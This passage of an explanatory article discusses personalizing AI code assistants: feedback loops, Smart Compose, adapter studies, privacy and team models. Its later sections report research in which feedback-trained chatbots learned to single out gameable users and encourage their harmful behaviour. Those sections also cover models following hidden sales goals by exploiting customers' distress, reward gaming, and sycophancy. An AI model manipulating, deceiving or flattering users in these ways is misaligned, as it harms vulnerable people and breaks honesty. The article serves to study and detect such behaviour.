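| 50% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 52% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 84% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Every increase in the share of personal data helps both groups, but novices' models stay about four times as far from what they want as experienced users' models until all the data is personal. With half personal data, the distances are 0.61 for novices and 0.15 for experienced users. The ratio is the same with no personal data and with 90 percent.

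This is because when the groups supply equal amounts of code, the average of all the models must equal the average of all the kept code. Kept code differs from the model by (1 − s) times the distance between the model and the user's preference. The two groups' differences must cancel out, so 0.8 times the experienced users' distance must equal 0.2 times the novices' distance.

The models are now linked, because each user's suggestions affect the pooled data that everyone else's model learns from. Researchers have extended the theory of stable points to cases where several learners each learn from and influence part of the data. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining all the learners at once still converges under suitable conditions. The half-personal example converges, and the part of the gap that closes most slowly shrinks by 38 percent per round.

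### What personalization gains

Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an e-mail, was an early large system of this kind. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google combined a neural network shared by all users with a small model for each person. The personal model counted short word sequences in the e-mails the user had sent over the past few months. Google chose this simple method because the personal models had to run on little computing power, be easy to retrain and comply with strict rules on user data.

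The system multiplied the personal model's probabilities by α and the shared model's by 1 − α, then added them. In one test account, the user had typed "Will this work for sm". The shared model suggested "small group?" and the personal model suggested "smartcompose." with a period. The combined model suggested "smartcompose?", with the personal model's word and the shared model's question mark.

Accuracy peaked at α = 0.4. After Google launched the personalized version, users clicked on suggestions about 6 percent more often, and exact matches with what people wrote rose by 10 percent. These are averages, so they don't show whether easily influenced users gained as much as others. In the naming example, mixing predictions gives the same result as mixing data, and a personal weight of 0.4 leaves novices' models at 0.34.

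The most detailed evidence on code comes from Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*. They studied 136 of the most active developers on Java projects at two open-source organizations, Apache and Spring. For each developer, they further trained a general completion model on that person's older code, then counted how often it exactly reproduced hidden parts of the newer code. They repeated the test after training the general model on code from the whole organization. The table gives results for the smallest model, which had 60 million parameters.

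| Extra training on | Examples per model | Developers with a significant gain | Developers with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own code | 1,000 to 46,600 | 41 (30%) | 3 |
| The organization's code | 17,600 to 908,100 | 87 (64%) | 1 |

Most gains were small. Among Apache developers whose results improved, the median increase in exact matches was 2 percentage points with their own code and 4 with the organization's. A few people gained more than 40 points, and those the researchers examined had written a lot of repetitive code specific to their project.

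Training on the organization's code seems to have worked better because there was more of it. When Giagnorio and colleagues cut it to the same number of examples as each developer's own code, for 20 developers, only five of the differences in exact matches were significant, and all five favored the developer's own code. The pattern was similar with a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, where training on their own code significantly helped 7 of 20 developers and training on the organization's code helped 11.

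These models are small by the standards of 2026, and current assistants can pick up much of a project's style just by reading nearby files. The study also compared predictions with code that developers had already written, and didn't show them any suggestions. So we can't tell from it how a personal model would change its user's code, or what would happen if the model were repeatedly retrained on the suggestions that user accepted. Nobody appears to have tracked personalized code models through such retraining.

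### Too little data, and too many models

Companies usually personalize a large model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the main model unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter trained on too few examples can make predictions worse. *Code2LoRA* (2026) tested separate adapters for 389 software projects, and 10.5 percent of them predicted worse than the unadapted model, mostly where the project had little training data. *Code2LoRA* also trained one network on 409 projects to generate an adapter for each, and only 1.3 percent of projects then did worse than with no adapter.

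In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They trained a separate adapter for each user on tasks that involved classifying or generating text, then looked for patterns the adapters shared. Thirty-two directions learned from one set of users accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions accounted for less than 1 percent.

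The LINEUP system learns a bank of shared components from many users. It selects and combines these based on a new user's history and current request, then adjusts only eight numbers for that person. The private adapters it was compared with had 4.19 million each. At two bytes per number, private adapters for a million users would take up 8.4 terabytes, while LINEUP's personal numbers would take up 16 megabytes. LINEUP also beat private adapters and the other methods on all 12 measures, although none of the six tasks involved code. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) infers a new user's adapter from a few interactions, without any training for that user.

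Sharing components solves much of the problem of sparse data, but it brings back some of the pooling. A user's eight numbers can only combine what the system learned from other people. If few of those people wanted convention A, the shared components may offer no good way to express a preference for it. The user's history can also be misleading. A novice who has been using the shared model at 0.2 has kept A only 36 percent of the time, so inferring preferences from kept code would suggest that this person mostly likes B.

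*Small Is Enough* (2026) addresses part of this problem in a tool that rewrites AI-edited text in a user's own style. Each training example pairs a machine-style version of a passage with the user's original. The adapter processes both, but training scores it only on the user's words, because otherwise it would also learn to imitate the machine's style. A code assistant could likewise train a personal adapter only on code its user wrote while suggestions were hidden.

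#### Privacy

A company can train a fully separate model without putting the user's code into anybody else's model, which is a clear advantage for privacy. But the personal model is itself sensitive. Google tested Smart Compose's shared model to make sure it had memorized only phrases used by many people. A personal model is useful largely because it memorizes phrases that only one person uses, so it needs as much protection as the e-mails or code it was trained on.

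### Teams and other groups

Programmers who share a project may not want the assistant to follow each person's taste. If separate models worked perfectly in the two-group example, novices would write all their names in style A and experienced users would use style B, often in the same files. A team can set one style with a written guide or an automatic formatter, and the assistant should then follow the team's rule even if its user prefers something else.

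For choices that no rule covers, a model for each team or organization is a practical compromise. Giagnorio and colleagues recommend an organizational model for most companies, because they have enough data to train it and only one model to maintain. With extra training, their small model did about as well as a general model more than 12 times its size. The training cost between $0.75 and $4.53 in rented computing, which a team of ten would recover in 4 to 24 weeks through cheaper predictions.

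But an organization's model is still shared, so the influence-share formula applies within the organization. If half the team resembles the experienced users in the example and half the novices, the team's model settles at 0.2, like the company-wide one.

Grouping people by preference would avoid this, because a model whose users all have the same preference settles at that preference, however much they differ in susceptibility. But sorting users by the code they keep can group people with different preferences. Suppose the current model proposes A 20 percent of the time. A user who always wants A but has a susceptibility of 0.95 keeps A 24 percent of the time. So does a user who ignores all suggestions and wants A 24 percent of the time. If these two were grouped together and supplied equal amounts of code, their model would settle at proposing A 28 percent of the time. The company would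 do better to sort users by what they write while suggestions are hidden.

### When the model can tell who is easily influenced

A separate model trained on the code its user keeps only imitates that user. The danger comes when a company rewards a model for getting favorable responses from users and also lets it tell them apart.

In the earlier example, the selective programmer never accepts a suggestion that doesn't fit, while the indiscriminate one accepts 30 percent of them. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is its probability of acceptance minus 0.25. A shared model that can detect a poor fit but can't tell which programmer is typing predicts a 15 percent acceptance rate and a reward of −0.10. It therefore shows nothing, and the selective programmer's rejections protect both users. A model that can tell them apart hides the suggestion from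 the selective programmer but shows it to the indiscriminate one, for an expected reward of 0.05.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a much more serious version of this in simulations. They trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In each round, they used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

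In the main experiment on targeting, users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drug use or violent urges. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. The others rated good advice highly. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, which for gameable users included traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily.

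Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade with an even smaller group. In retraining on kept code, by contrast, a group that supplies 2 percent of the data can hardly change a shared model. A reward-trained model that can identify the group can behave differently with its members instead of settling on one behavior for all users.

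In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions didn't mention gullibility and differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster. In another version, users had no descriptions and both kinds began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75 percent of gameable users and 20 percent of the others. Removing names and job titles from a code assistant's inputs would therefore not guarantee equal treatment, since the way people respond to suggestions can reveal who accepts them easily.

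Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But when the chatbot's task was to book tickets with a faulty tool, training on the filtered data taught it to talk users out of booking instead of claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

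Standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, also did not reveal the problem. The chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training, so a company that looked only at average results would see nothing wrong.

These experiments show that the effect can happen but don't measure how often it does. They used small models from 2024 and simulated users designed to reward harmful answers. Real users may be susceptible to a model's suggestions without being gameable, since a programmer who copies a suggested variable name may still object strongly to broken code. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, but they didn't test this. Their reasoning is plausible because such an adapter wouldn't have to identify the user.

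#### Evidence since 2024

Training on feedback from real users has produced a milder form of gaming. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions" from its users. Users had often given these reactions to friendly goodbyes, so the most strongly tuned version began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. A moderately tuned version reached 2.0 percent without becoming repetitive. The result does not show that the model aimed these phrases at particular people.

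Information about the user can also make a model more agreeable without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving models a stored profile of the user was associated with more agreement, though not in every model. The paper suggests that models often personalize by mirroring the user, and recommends methods that also offer other perspectives. A code assistant can harmlessly mirror a user's naming style, but if it mirrors the user's insecure database code, it repeats the vulnerabilities.

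The largest recent test concerns instructions instead of training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without a sales goal, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

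Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. To check that the models were targeting vulnerability, the researchers compared each message with one in which the customer described the opposite situation. Among the nine open-source models, the instruction increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty.

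The models exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject 3.4 points less than customers who claimed to know it well. Lack of knowledge is the weakness closest to being a novice programmer, so novices may not be the natural target. The behavior also isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies.

The paired-message method that Jiang and colleagues used would also suit code assistants, which they didn't study. A company could send its model the same unfinished file twice, once with the history of a user who accepts nearly everything and once with the history of a user who rejects most suggestions. If the first history led to worse code, the model would be treating people differently according to how easily they accept suggestions.
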